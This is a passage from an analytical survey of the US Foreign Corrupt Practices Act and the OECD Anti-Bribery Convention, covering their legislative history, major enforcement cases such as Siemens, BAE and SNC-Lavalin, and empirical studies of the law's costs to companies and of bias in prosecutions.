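Business groups kept complaining about lost contracts, especially in aerospace, arms and large construction projects, where the customer is usually a government. Besides tax deductions, some of their rivals had help from embassy staff who, according to Brewster, told them which officials to pay and arranged for "consultants" to deliver the money. The companies also disliked the accounting rules. In the auditors' survey of 1981, about 55 per cent of respondents said that compliance had cost more than it was worth.

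Ronald Reagan's administration, which wanted to promote exports, took their side. A bill to weaken the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act passed the Senate in November 1981 (Brennan 1984, *Amending the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*). Its counterpart in the House failed, and supporters introduced both again in the next Congress. The Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable, the National Association of Manufacturers and a coalition called the Emergency Committee for American Trade kept lobbying for changes through the decade.

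Congress never repealed the ban, and scholars disagree about why. Ellen Gutterman, whose account Brewster summarises, argues that opposition to corruption was such a strong norm in American politics that no legislator could defend a vote to permit bribery, whatever the ban cost. Brewster replies that the norm would not have been enough if the ban had seriously harmed companies. She argues that they could tolerate it because enforcement was weak. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations gave the agencies few resources to enforce the law, and by her count the agencies brought only 40 cases in its first twenty years.

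The two explanations complement each other. A norm against voting for bribery explains why the text of the law survived, and the companies' complaints help explain why there were few prosecutions, since the government could limit enforcement without a vote. Difficulty getting evidence from abroad also kept the number of cases down. Testing Gutterman's theory would require a period of heavy enforcement against American companies alone, and there was none before 1997.

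In August 1988 Congress finally amended the act as part of a large trade law. The changes softened it in several ways:

- **Grease payments.** The law now expressly allowed small payments to speed up routine official actions.
- **Agents.** Under the 1977 act a company was liable if it knew, or had "reason to know", that its agent would pass money to an official. Blumenthal had called that phrase too vague for a criminal law in 1977, and Congress now removed it. A company that deliberately avoids finding out still counts as knowing.
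- **Defences.** A company could defend a payment that the host country's written laws allowed, or a genuine business expense such as bringing officials to see a factory.

The same law directed the president to seek an agreement in the OECD, to which most of the rich exporting countries belong. Exporters got a milder statute and a promise that the government would try to hold their rivals to similar rules, while supporters of the ban kept its main provisions.

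### Why the rivals eventually signed

American officials had been seeking a treaty since before the act passed. In 1975 the Senate unanimously asked for bribery rules in the world trade talks, but other governments replied that corruption was not a trade issue. In 1976 the OECD adopted a declaration with a general principle against bribery, but did not follow it up.

The United States pushed hardest at the United Nations. It proposed a treaty under which both home and host countries would punish bribery, help each other with evidence and require companies to disclose payments to officials and agents. A working group had met three times by April 1977. The effort failed amid Cold War politics and a dispute over whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. Similar efforts later stalled in the World Trade Organization. Other governments wanted better access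 to the American market in exchange for a bribery rule, and American negotiators would not make concessions for something they considered a matter of principle.

Some large American companies had meanwhile come to prefer a treaty to repeal. Brewster names General Electric, Boeing and Merck. General Electric, which had settled a case under the act, came to believe it would do better without bribery as long as its competitors had to follow the same rule. It lobbied foreign governments through the International Chamber of Commerce. The Sunlight Foundation adds that such companies found it awkward to run units in different countries under different standards. Griffith and Lee's theory predicts this behaviour from exporters who cannot get rid of a ban.

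Opinion outside the United States was changing too. In the 1960s respected scholars had argued that bribes could help a poor country by getting business past a rigid bureaucracy. By the 1990s economists had evidence that corruption held back development, and World Bank staff had seen projects fail in corrupt countries. In 1996 the bank's president, James Wolfensohn, promised to deal with "the cancer of corruption". Transparency International, founded in 1993, included former World Bank staff and worked with the chief American negotiator, Daniel Tarullo, to win over other governments.

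In 1994 the OECD recommended that its members act against foreign bribery, but did not oblige them to do anything in particular. Members could not agree even to recommend ending tax deductions for bribes until 1996.

Germany, France and Britain resisted a binding treaty at first because they feared losing arms and infrastructure contracts. According to Brewster, corruption scandals at home made this resistance harder to sustain. The French government could not risk looking soft on corruption while scandals were breaking in France and others were in the news in Italy and Germany. A treaty let leaders show voters that they were acting and then move on. It also limited the commercial risk, since the main competitors would sign together. This lower risk may also explain why Japan signed, but that is an inference from who signed, not from a record of Japanese decisions.

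American pressure mattered, though accounts differ on how much. Denler (2022), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments*, credits "intense political pressure" from Washington with turning recommendations into a binding convention. Lady (2022), in a doctoral thesis, describes an American campaign that combined appeals to values with hard bargaining. But the United States had also pressed for a treaty in the 1970s and failed, so pressure alone cannot explain the convention. The European scandals and the new view of corruption came only after that first attempt. Signing was also less of a burden than it looked, and most signatories did little to enforce their laws for years.

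### The 1997 convention and the 1998 act

Thirty-three countries signed the OECD Convention in December 1997, and it took effect in February 1999. Article 1 requires each party to criminalize offering, promising or giving a foreign official an undue advantage to win business. Like the American law, it covers only those who pay bribes. Other articles require the parties to adopt accounting rules against hidden funds and to help one another with evidence and extradition, help that American prosecutors had badly needed.

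Two provisions are meant to stop governments from signing and then doing nothing. Article 5 forbids a government to let economic or political considerations influence a bribery investigation or prosecution, which on paper outlaws shielding a national exporter. Under Article 12, experts from other member countries examine each party's law and then its enforcement. The OECD publishes their report, and the country under review cannot veto it. If the country ignores the recommendations, the examiners cannot impose a fine or a trade penalty. They can only review it again, write to its leaders or criticise it in public.

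Congress changed American law to match in 1998. The Senate Banking Committee's *The International Anti-Bribery Act of 1998* (1998) describes the main changes, which the committee approved 18 to 0. The new law extended the ban to cover bribes to officials of international organisations and payments for "any improper advantage". It also made American companies liable for bribes arranged entirely abroad. Under the 1977 act, prosecutors had needed to show some use of the mail or another channel of American commerce.

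The change that mattered most to foreign competitors extended the law to people and companies that were neither American nor listed in the United States, if they did anything to further a bribe while on American territory. A German sales manager who met a go-between in Miami to arrange a payment to a minister in Peru would now be breaking American law. The committee wanted courts to read the provision broadly, without requiring much physical connection to the United States.

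The 1977 act already covered foreign issuers, even though Blumenthal had asked the House to leave them out to avoid offending other governments. Brewster argues that prosecutors rarely used the act against foreign issuers before the convention.

The reasons Congress gave had also changed. The Senate committee mentioned democracy and honest business, but dwelt on the disadvantage American companies had suffered since 1977 and cited alleged foreign bribery in contracts worth nearly $80 billion. The stated purpose of the bill in the House Commerce Committee's *International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act of 1998* (1998) was "to improve the competitiveness of American business and promote foreign commerce".

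## Enforcement after the OECD convention, in the United States and elsewhere

American prosecutors began to use the FCPA in earnest around the time the OECD Convention was concluded. Brewster counted the settlements and convictions the Justice Department and the SEC obtained in the act's first twenty years and in the next twenty, and compared the ten largest penalties from each period.

| | 1977–1996 | 1997–2016 |
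|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 | 428 |
| Average of the ten largest penalties | about $10 million | $484 million |
| Largest penalty | $68.5 million (General Electric, 1992) | $800 million (Siemens, 2008) |
| Foreign companies among the ten largest | 0 | 7 |

Brewster puts the early average under $10 million, though the ten fines she lists average slightly more. General Electric and Lockheed paid nine-tenths of the total, and the other eight fines averaged just over $1 million. Inflation explains very little of the gap between these fines and later ones. In constant dollars, the tenth-largest penalty of the later period, paid by the French engineering company Technip, was more than twice the ten early fines combined.

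The seven foreign penalties were against Siemens of Germany, BAE of Britain, the French companies Alstom, Total and Technip, the Dutch-based VimpelCom, and the Italian group ENI with its Dutch subsidiary. Most cases, however, still involved American companies or their subsidiaries abroad. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, a later article, has a newer list of ten companies, all foreign except Goldman Sachs. The newer list also counts money that the United States let companies pay to other governments, so VimpelCom's penalty is $835 million there and $397.6 million in Brewster's.

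These figures count prosecutions and don't show how much bribery took place. One scheme can produce several cases, because both agencies may act and the Justice Department may also charge subsidiaries and managers. In 2024 the number of American enforcement actions rose while the number of bribery schemes behind them fell, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse's *2024 FCPA Year in Review*. A tenfold rise in cases could also accompany a fall in bribery, if companies became more afraid of prosecutors. The OECD once tried to measure foreign bribery from 427 concluded cases, but such a sample includes only people who got caught. A count of prosecutions still helps show when home states regulate, because it records what a government was willing and able to do. Calculating a rate of enforcement would require knowing how many bribes companies paid.

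### How the treaty helped American prosecutors

Long before the treaty, prosecutors could reach foreign companies with securities registered in the United States. In 1983 the SEC extended its rules to foreign companies whose shares trade on American exchanges through depositary receipts, certificates that a bank issues against shares held abroad. Few companies used these receipts at the time, but by 1997 almost every large multinational had an American listing of some kind.

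The companies' own governments were an obstacle to American prosecutions. Many saw nothing wrong with bribes paid abroad. Lord Young, a British trade minister, said that in some parts of the world a company had to pay kickbacks if it wanted business. Swedish diplomats told a World Bank official that Washington could easily forbid its arms makers to bribe, because its embassies could pressure buyers for them instead. A government that held such views could treat an American prosecution as moral imperialism and threaten to retaliate. It could also refuse to hand over the bank records.

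American companies were therefore the easiest to prosecute, and each case against one of them helped a foreign rival. This harm to American companies is the cost *s* in the game between two home states. Successive administrations had kept it low by bringing few cases.

In Brewster's account, the convention removed the obstacles. The major exporting governments had now agreed in a binding treaty that foreign bribery was a crime, so they could no longer dismiss the American law as peculiar to the United States. The treaty's official commentary also endorsed broad jurisdiction that did not require "an extensive physical connection" between the bribe and the prosecuting country, so a payment through an American bank could be enough. The treaty also required the parties to share evidence, and their new laws created officials who investigated the same offence and could carry out that duty.

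Some of this help is on record. When the American engineering company KBR settled in 2009, the Justice Department thanked the authorities in France, Italy, Switzerland and Britain. A French inquiry into Technip's bribes in Nigeria had earlier produced tips about Technip and Halliburton, KBR's former parent. Brewster reports, from an interview, that foreign officials sometimes passed evidence quietly because openly helping Washington against a company from their own country would have hurt their careers.

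Prosecutors could now follow a competition-neutral strategy, charging American companies and their foreign rivals alike, and they promoted it publicly. Alice Fisher, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, told lawyers in 2006 that enforcement was "good for U.S. business" because it stopped competitors from gaining an unfair advantage. Her successor Lanny Breuer said in 2010 that more than half of the corporate cases resolved in the previous five years had involved foreign companies or their American subsidiaries. Both were defending their work to corporate lawyers, so the speeches are better evidence of the strategy than of its results. Whether prosecutors went beyond neutrality and favoured American companies is disputed. The legal scholars Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis have found higher penalties for foreign companies.

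In Brewster's argument, the other governments only had to supply evidence and stop obstructing American cases, not prosecute anyone. In terms of the five conditions for a costly rule, the treaty mattered more because it let the United States apply its own ban to foreign rivals than because the rivals' governments adopted the ban.

### Siemens

Siemens, the German engineering group, spent more than $805 million on bribes over about ten years from the mid-1990s, according to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*. Executives used bribery budgets in the tens of millions to win contracts from officials in Argentina, China, Iraq, Israel, Venezuela and elsewhere.

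German police acted first, raiding Siemens's headquarters in Munich and the homes of several executives in 2006. Siemens, which had shares listed in the United States, then disclosed possible violations to the Justice Department and the SEC. The American authorities opened their own investigation and exchanged findings with the Munich prosecutors.

The case ended in December 2008 with settlements in both countries. Siemens paid $450 million to the Justice Department, $350 million to the SEC and about $800 million to German authorities. The parent company and its Argentine subsidiary pleaded guilty to violating the FCPA's accounting rules, and the subsidiaries in Bangladesh and Venezuela pleaded guilty to conspiracy. American sentencing guidelines would have allowed a fine of up to $2.7 billion. None of this $1.6 billion in settlements went to the countries whose officials Siemens had bribed.

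Germany had several reasons to cooperate. The convention obliged it to prosecute foreign bribery and share evidence, and the Munich prosecutors already had a case of their own. Much of the contact was directly between prosecutors rather than through the national governments. Once Siemens had disclosed its payments, the United States could have punished the company without German help, but Germany would then have had little say in the outcome. By cooperating, Germany received half of the money. The Americans also accepted Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, as the outside monitor of the company's reforms. He was the first non-American monitor they had agreed to.

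It is harder to say which of these reasons mattered most. The settlement terms show what Germany gained, but not whether anyone in Berlin or Munich acted to gain it. The raid came before the American investigation, so fear of an American case cannot easily explain why the Germans began theirs.

### Other explanations for the surge

The timing fits Brewster's theory poorly. She dates the change to 1997 and says the Justice Department had more than 75 open investigations in 1998. But one of the articles she cites for that number appeared in March 1997, nine months before governments signed the convention and almost two years before it took effect. SEC officials were also predicting more cases that spring. Perhaps officials expected the negotiations to succeed, as Brewster suggests, or the Clinton administration may have decided to enforce the law regardless of the negotiations.

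The large increase in cases came late. The agencies brought at most five cases a year before 2001, twelve in 2001, and a peak of 56 in 2010. Brewster replies that investigations take years, especially when the evidence is abroad. That explains the wait until 2001 well, but it doesn't explain the surge at the end of the decade nearly as well, since the Siemens case took only about two years from the police raid to the settlement.

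The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 helps fill that gap. Congress passed it after accounting fraud at Enron and other companies. It requires listed companies, including foreign ones, to report on their internal financial controls, and makes executives personally liable for what they certify. Companies began checking their books more carefully and found bribes. Brewster accepts that the act was almost certainly a cause of the surge, but points out that the agencies had moved more staff onto bribery cases and opened more investigations before 2002.

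Negotiated settlements made it easier to turn these discoveries into cases. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company pays a penalty and carries out agreed reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge. Companies have strong reasons to settle, because a conviction can bar them from government contracts, and those that report themselves can hope for lenient terms. They also do much of the investigating at their own expense. Walmart reportedly spent more than $100 million investigating allegations of bribery in Mexico and elsewhere. Prosecutors can therefore resolve many more cases without hiring many more lawyers.

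Self-reporting also weakens the claim that the treaty was necessary. When a foreign company hands over its own records, American prosecutors don't have to ask its government for them. But company disclosures and foreign investigations often complemented each other. Siemens came forward only after German police had raided it, and BAE's case grew out of a British investigation.

Another explanation comes from *Inspirations from the US' Increasingly Aggressive Enforcement*, which argues that the SEC and the Justice Department each pursued their usual missions as foreign bribery gradually became part of them. It rejects the idea that a single "state actor" chose a strategy. The SEC's mission is to protect investors, so false accounts are a more natural target for it than bribes. Up to 1998, only four of more than 300 SEC enforcement actions relied on the bribery ban itself.

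A blunter version of this explanation is that bringing these cases helped prosecutors' careers. Defending companies in FCPA cases became lucrative for law firms, so prosecutors who made their names in the field stood to gain from its growth. The evidence is circumstantial, but this motive would explain why they sought large fines whatever the company's nationality. Prosecutors were ambitious before 1997 too, however, so something else must have made FCPA cases a good way to advance a career. Brewster notes that both agencies changed course together and kept to the new course under presidents of both parties, which also makes it unlikely that one official's priorities were responsible.

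The treaty best explains why American prosecutors could pursue so many foreign companies without a serious quarrel with their governments. Sarbanes-Oxley and negotiated settlements better explain the number of cases. Nobody can measure each contribution separately with only one country and one turning point to study. The United States paused enforcement in 2025 while the treaty was still in force, so a treaty is evidently not enough to keep enforcement going.

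### The other parties to the convention

Most governments that signed the convention did much less to enforce it. Brewster found that by the end of 2012, fifteen years after the signing, only thirteen parties had convicted anyone of foreign bribery. The OECD reports that by the end of 2024 the parties had together punished at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings, and had imposed another 201 civil or administrative sanctions. Sixteen of the 46 parties had not reported any sanctions. New criminal sanctions against individuals have also fallen, from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year since then.

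According to OECD (2022), 264 companies had been punished in criminal cases by the end of 2021. The United States had punished 155 of them, nearly three-fifths, though it accounted for about 9 per cent of world exports. France had punished 23, Britain 16, and Germany and Switzerland 12 each. Japan exported about as much as France but had punished only two. Russia, also a party to the convention, had punished none in criminal proceedings. China is not a party.

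Germany leads by a wide margin if one counts people instead of companies, with 354 of the 687 individuals. But its total includes defendants whose cases ended when they met a condition such as paying money to a charity. The American total covers only cases that involved the bribery ban, and the OECD records accounting offences in a separate table. The 155 therefore exclude the guilty plea of Siemens's parent company, the best-known case under the FCPA.

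The OECD tries to raise these numbers through peer review. Two member countries lead each review. They send the government a long questionnaire, visit to interview prosecutors, companies and journalists, and bring a draft report to the Working Group on Bribery in Paris. The group meets four times a year and, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, adopts reports by "consensus minus one", which means the country under review cannot veto the report. Police and prosecutors from member countries also meet twice a year to compare methods. These contacts may matter as much as the reports, since the officials may later need one another's evidence.

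The current round of reviews focuses on enforcement. In July 2026 the OECD group praised progress in Latvia and found significant shortcomings in Slovakia (Boguslawski, 2026, *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do*). Reviewers struggle to prove that a government prosecutes too little, because the convention sets no minimum for budgets, staff or cases. A small country with no convictions may be shielding its exporters, or they may have paid few bribes.

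### Britain drops the Saudi inquiry

Shielding is easier to see when a government stops an investigation that has already begun. In the mid-2000s Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating whether BAE, the country's largest arms company, had made about $2 billion in corrupt payments to Saudi officials. The investigation concerned Al-Yamamah, a contract negotiated under Margaret Thatcher to sell Tornado aircraft and other weapons to Saudi Arabia.

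Tony Blair's government had the inquiry stopped in December 2006. It said continuing would endanger relations with Saudi Arabia and the intelligence the Saudis shared. Many people in London and abroad suspected that exports and jobs were the real reason. Article 5 of the convention forbids both diplomatic and economic considerations from influencing an investigation. But in 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the SFO's director had acted lawfully in giving way to a Saudi threat to end cooperation against terrorism.

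The United States then opened its own investigation of BAE. According to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, the SFO responded with a new inquiry into the company's dealings in Tanzania. Both cases ended in 2010. BAE paid $400 million in the United States, where it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, to making false statements about its FCPA compliance programme, and to breaking arms export law. In Britain it agreed to pay $50 million over accounting offences. It did not plead guilty to bribery in either country.

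Britain's protection of BAE partly failed because the United States could also act against the company and was willing to. It had a commercial interest in doing so, since American arms makers compete with BAE. In 2008 the OECD's reviewers warned that foreign partners and development banks might have to take extra care with British companies if Britain did not modernise its law. The Bribery Act of 2010 modernised it, making companies liable for failing to prevent bribery unless they had adequate procedures in place. The Act also covers any foreign company that does part of its business in Britain, so Britain, like the United States, can now prosecute its exporters' foreign rivals.

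### Canada and SNC-Lavalin

In Canada the government tried to influence a prosecution and the prosecutors resisted. In 2015 police charged SNC-Lavalin, a Montreal engineering company, alleging that it had paid about C$48 million to Libyan officials between 2001 and 2011 and had defrauded Libyan organisations of about C$130 million. A conviction could have barred the company from federal contracts for up to ten years.

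SNC-Lavalin lobbied for a law that would let it settle, and in 2018 Parliament passed one as part of a budget bill. It allows prosecutors to offer a company a "remediation agreement", which resembles an American deferred prosecution agreement. In foreign bribery cases they may not consider the national economic interest, a restriction that follows Article 5 of the convention. In September of that year, the director of public prosecutions, Kathleen Roussel, decided not to offer SNC-Lavalin an agreement.

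The attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, had the power to overrule her. For several months Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, his staff and senior officials urged Wilson-Raybould to consider doing so, citing jobs and the risk that the company would move its headquarters out of Montreal. She refused. Trudeau moved her to another ministry in January 2019, and she resigned from the cabinet in February after The Globe and Mail reported the pressure. In August the federal ethics commissioner, Mario Dion, found that Trudeau had broken the Conflict of Interest Act by trying to influence her decision. Trudeau accepted responsibility but would not apologise for defending Canadian jobs.

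The company never got its remediation agreement. In December 2019 its construction subsidiary pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and agreed to a fine of C$280 million, and prosecutors withdrew the other charges. This matches an entry in the OECD's table of punished companies for a Canadian company that pleaded guilty to one count of fraud linked to foreign bribery.

The threat to leave Montreal illustrates the theory's fifth condition, that a home state regulates more readily when companies cannot easily leave. Roussel and Wilson-Raybould did not yield to the threat, and the outcome depended heavily on their independence. Both the British and the Canadian affairs became public because an investigation was already under way when politicians intervened. A government that never opens an investigation leaves much less evidence, so known cases probably understate how often home states shield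 their exporters.

### France's answer to American fines

French companies paid three of the ten largest FCPA penalties up to 2016, and the Alstom case caused the most anger. Alstom, which made trains and power-station equipment, paid more than $75 million in bribes to win $4 billion in contracts in Indonesia, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the Bahamas. It refused for years to cooperate with American investigators, who arrested some of its executives. In December 2014, on the day its shareholders approved the sale of its main power business to General Electric, it agreed to plead guilty and pay $772 million.

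Many people in Paris concluded that the Justice Department had helped an American company buy a weakened French rival. Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, said he believed that Alstom's chief executive had agreed to the sale to escape prosecution himself. A parliamentary inquiry did not find that the Americans had acted in bad faith, but it stressed that such cases could weaken French companies. In *Building Multilateral Anticorruption Enforcement*, Brewster and Dryden wrote that other OECD governments also worried about bias against their companies, and predicted that the United States would defer to those governments more as they did more enforcement themselves.

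France passed the Sapin II law in 2016. It lets prosecutors settle corruption cases quickly without a conviction, much as American prosecutors do, and requires large companies to run anti-bribery programmes. French multinationals supported it. The legal journalist Olivia Dufour, quoted in *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, explains that companies accepted tougher rules at home to avoid proceedings in the United States. This is close to what Griffith and Lee's theory predicts.

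France and the United States reached their first joint settlement in 2018, with the bank Société Générale. They split its $585 million penalty for foreign bribery equally, and the Americans let French authorities supervise the bank's reforms. When Airbus settled in 2020, France collected about $1.8 billion and the United States $294.5 million. Sapin II gave France a say in the terms and kept much of the money there, but the companies still paid heavily, so the law did not shield them as Blair's government had shielded BAE.

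Joint settlements of this kind have become the usual way to resolve the largest cases, though they are still few. The OECD found 31 between December 2008, when Siemens settled, and March 2026 (anticor.world, 2026). Host states sometimes receive part of the money. When the Swiss company ABB settled in 2022 over bribes to managers of South Africa's state electricity company, South Africa received the largest share. But only Brazil, Switzerland and the United States took part in the 2016 settlement with Odebrecht, a Brazilian builder that had bribed officials in a dozen countries.

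France may also be unusual. The political scientists Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found that countries enforced their own bans more after American cases against their companies. Elizabeth Acorn and Michael Allen, with more data, found no lasting increase after joint prosecutions. Even in France, the parts of Sapin II that did not involve the Americans took effect slowly. The French Anti-Corruption Agency imposed its first fine for an inadequate prevention programme in 2026, according to anticor.world's *AFA* (2026), ten years after Sapin II became law.

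## Statistical studies of costs to companies and bias in prosecution

American exporters complained for decades that they lost business because of the FCPA, and after the Alstom case many people in France believed that American prosecutors were helping American companies. Researchers have tested both claims statistically. They have also studied whether American prosecutions push other governments to enforce their own bans, and whether companies now bribe less.

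D'Souza (2009) points out in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* that nobody has a record of the bribes. Most studies therefore look for changes in exports or foreign direct investment (company spending on building or buying businesses abroad) to countries known for corruption. These studies provide better evidence of lost business than of bribery.

### What the ban cost American companies

In the best-known study, *Forbidden Payment* (1995), James Hines found that four indicators of American business activity in bribe-prone countries all fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the FCPA had weakened American companies' competitive position without doing much to reduce the role of bribery in foreign business, which suggests that rivals took the contracts and presumably paid the bribes. In the game between two home states, this would mean that the sales at stake (*s*) were large.

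The main weakness is that Hines studied only American companies, as *Corruption and Cross-Border Investment* notes. German and Japanese investors may have been leaving the same countries at the same time. D'Souza adds that the early studies of the FCPA often failed to control for world events such as the 1970s oil crisis, and relied on rough measures of corruption such as news articles about bribery. A shock that hit corrupt countries hardest would have driven American investment out of them even without the new law.

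*How Taxing is Corruption on International Investors?* (Wei, 1997) compares American investors with those from other countries. It covers investment from fourteen home countries in forty-five host countries in 1990 and 1991, when the United States was still the only major investor that punished foreign bribery. Americans invested less in corrupt countries, but so did everyone else, and the Americans were not clearly more cautious than the average investor from a rich country. If the FCPA had been losing them a great deal of business, they should have avoided corrupt countries more than other investors did.

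Wei's estimate of how much corruption deters investors in general is less stable. In the 1997 paper, he estimated that an increase in a host country's corruption from Singapore's level to Mexico's would reduce foreign investment as much as raising the tax on foreign companies by about 21 percentage points. In the version he published in 2000, which used twelve home countries, he put the figure at fifty points.

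The two results may conflict only because the studies used different methods. Hines followed one country's companies over time, while Wei compared many countries' companies at one moment. If Americans had been unusually willing to invest in corrupt countries before 1977, and the FCPA brought them down to the average, Hines would find a sharp fall, Wei would find no difference, and both would be right. The cost may also have faded by 1990, after a decade in which companies saw how rarely the government prosecuted anyone. Or the oil crisis may explain much of what Hines found. Settling the matter would require following American and foreign investors through the same years, before and after the ban, which neither study does.

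Other early work is just as mixed. Paul Beck, Michael Maher and Adrian Tschoegl found that the FCPA hurt American business mainly where American companies had no regional advantage, perhaps because companies with an advantage can win without bribes. But a survey of companies in Nigeria found no significant disadvantage for American multinationals.

Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, which was stricter than most of its competitors' laws, provides a more recent test. Stefan Zeume found that British companies operating in corrupt countries lost market value because of the Act, while competitors with no British connection gained value. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) reports this result and adds that the British companies opened fewer subsidiaries and made fewer acquisitions outside the rich countries. Zeume's study is stronger evidence than Hines's that a stricter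 law at home helps foreign rivals, because Zeume also measured the effect on the rivals. But market value reflects what investors expect, and they may have expected tougher enforcement than Britain delivered.

The Act also applied to some of those rivals. Sanseverino, in *The Impact of Anti-Corruption Laws*, found that American multinationals subject to it cut back their business in high-risk countries, compared with American companies that were not. Even a country much smaller than the United States can therefore make foreign companies that do business there bear part of the cost of its rule.

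### What changed when rivals faced the same law

In 1989 Beck and Maher published a model whose results match those of the game between two home states. In the model, companies subject to a ban on bribery lose business if the ban covers only some of those competing for a contract, but not if it covers nearly all of them. A partial ban would also leave the host country with about as much investment and bribery as before.

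D'Souza studied what happened when the OECD Convention extended the ban to other exporters. She used data on trade between 143 exporting and 155 importing countries, and drew on differences in when governments brought in their new laws. After a country made foreign bribery a crime, its exports to more corrupt countries fell relative to its exports to less corrupt ones. The average relative fall was 5.6 per cent for a difference in corruption about as large as that between Italy and Croatia.

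The effect was much bigger for standard goods, at 13.1 per cent, than for specialised ones, at 3.3 per cent. An official who wants a bribe can easily buy a standard product from another seller who will pay one. D'Souza also suggests that bribes are easier to hide in a specialised contract, such as one for defence equipment. If so, the smaller fall for specialised goods may mean that the bribery continued.

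Her figures leave out services, including the construction work involved in many bribery cases. She also dates the change from each country's new law, although most governments hardly enforced their laws for years afterward, so the result is best read as the effect of a threat of punishment.

Christensen and colleagues studied how investment changed after the United States began heavy enforcement against foreign companies, which they date to 2005. They compare investment from 135 home countries in 145 host countries between 2002 and 2012. After 2004, investment in corrupt countries by the convention's original signatories fell by about 2.8 per cent relative to their investment elsewhere and to investment by other countries. The fall was 2.9 per cent for signatories other than the United States, and smaller for the United States alone, where the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from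 zero. American companies thus do not seem to have been put at a disadvantage against companies from other rich countries.

The percentages understate the fall in investment. Many pairs of countries had no investment, so the researchers added one to every figure before calculating, which makes 2.8 per cent a share of the investment plus one. The finding about the United States rests on one home country, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate loss.

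Other things changed around 2005, including accounting rules, so Christensen and colleagues checked the result against individual companies. They compared non-American companies within reach of American prosecutors, because they had a US stock listing or US operations, with non-American companies that had neither. In corrupt countries, the companies within reach cut their capital spending by 16 to 18 per cent more than the others. In cleaner countries, the two groups did not clearly differ. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the national figures that American law caused the fall. It may exaggerate the size of the fall, though, because companies outside American reach could have expanded to take the business, which would widen the gap.

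Two other studies appear to contradict the finding on American companies. *Kicking Back against Kickbacks* reports that growth in US investment in a host country drops after the first FCPA case over bribes paid there, especially where the rule of law is weak. Ji, in *In the Aftermath of Foreign Bribery*, also finds that enforcement strongly deters American multinationals from investing abroad. But neither result shows that American companies lost ground to investors from other countries, who may have cut back as well. A prosecution also publicizes corruption in the host country, and some investors may have stayed away because of that corruption rather than fear of the Justice Department.

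Companies bear some of the cost whether or not they would have paid bribes. Christensen and colleagues found that companies whose structure makes internal controls hard to run, such as those with complicated operations, cut spending in corrupt countries by 26 per cent more than others. Companies subject to the FCPA also spent about 43 days longer checking a business in a corrupt country before buying it. Walmart paid $282 million to settle its bribery case in 2019, after spending $613 million on the investigation and another $294 million on a compliance programme. Companies would still bear these compliance costs (*c*) under a treaty that bound every rival.

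### Who took the business

Companies from countries outside the convention, such as China, did not on average replace the investors who withdrew. Christensen and colleagues estimate that investment from these countries in corrupt host countries fell by 0.1 per cent after 2004, and their margin of error allows a rise of at most 0.8 per cent. Corrupt host countries therefore received less foreign investment overall, which supports Davis's worry that heavy enforcement can hurt poor countries.

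An important exception to the average is host countries where an outside country already had some investment in 2004. The outside country's investment there rose by about a third as much as investment from the convention's signatories fell. Where it already held at least 1 per cent of all foreign investment in the host country, the rise was 43 per cent as large as the fall. The signatories also withdrew more from these host countries. Outside companies needed local staff, offices and contacts to replace the signatories' investment, and companies starting from nothing could not do so quickly.

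A home state that is considering regulating alone should therefore check whether unregulated rivals already sell to the same customers, not just whether such rivals exist. But the data end in 2012, the year before China launched its Belt and Road programme of investment abroad. Chinese companies have had time to build a presence since then, so the same enforcement might now shift more business to them.

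### Penalties for American and foreign companies

The usual evidence that prosecutors favour American companies is that foreign ones pay larger penalties. Choi and Davis (2014), in *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, studied the FCPA cases that the Justice Department and the SEC resolved from 2004 to 2011. Penalties were higher when the bribery was more serious, when the parent company was foreign, and when foreign regulators took part in the case.

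*Severity of US sanctions against foreign firms* covers a longer period, from 1978 to 2019. After controlling for other influences on penalties, it finds that foreign companies paid $43.3 million more on average than American ones, or about 69 per cent of the average penalty. It concludes that the government treats American companies more favourably. A few enormous settlements can greatly change an average like this. Timing also affects the comparison, because prosecutors brought nearly all the foreign cases after 2004, when penalties were far higher than in the FCPA's early decades.

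At least part of the gap could arise without bias, because foreign cases take more effort and carry more diplomatic risk, which gives prosecutors reason to bring only the worst ones. If they pursued every American bribe above $1 million but only foreign bribes above $20 million, foreign companies would pay much more on average even under the same scale of penalties. Choi and Davis control for the size of the scheme, which partly addresses this problem, but no data set records everything prosecutors know about a case. Companies also differ in how far they cooperate.

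Choi and Davis also estimated how much bribery companies from each home country were likely to be committing in each host country, and compared those estimates with the total penalties. Although an individual American company paid less once caught, American companies as a group bore a disproportionately large share of the penalties for their estimated share of the bribery. Choi and Davis think this is probably because evidence against American companies is easier to get.

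Christensen and colleagues studied 6,488 multinationals based in the convention's member countries and found that only 1.6 per cent faced an FCPA action between 2005 and 2017. Compared with similar foreign companies that had no American ties, American companies were about two percentage points more likely to face an action, and foreign companies with a US listing were about five points more likely. The difference between these two figures may be due to chance. The results are consistent with some bias against foreign companies, but they fit a simpler explanation equally well, that prosecutors bring cases where they have jurisdiction and evidence.

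None of this looks like the kind of shielding Britain attempted for BAE. American prosecutors brought more than twice as many cases against American companies as against foreign ones, and a government that wanted to protect its exporters would not prosecute them.

### Politics in the choice of cases

Prosecutors might instead favour friendly governments. An FCPA case can embarrass the government whose officials took the bribes, and Kazakhstan once lobbied the State Department to stop an investigation into payments to its officials. McLean (2012), in *Cross-National Patterns in FCPA Enforcement*, looked for signs of such influence in cases from January 2000 to July 2011. He counted the cases connected with each of 127 host countries. Fifty-seven countries had at least one case, and the average was 1.4 cases per country.

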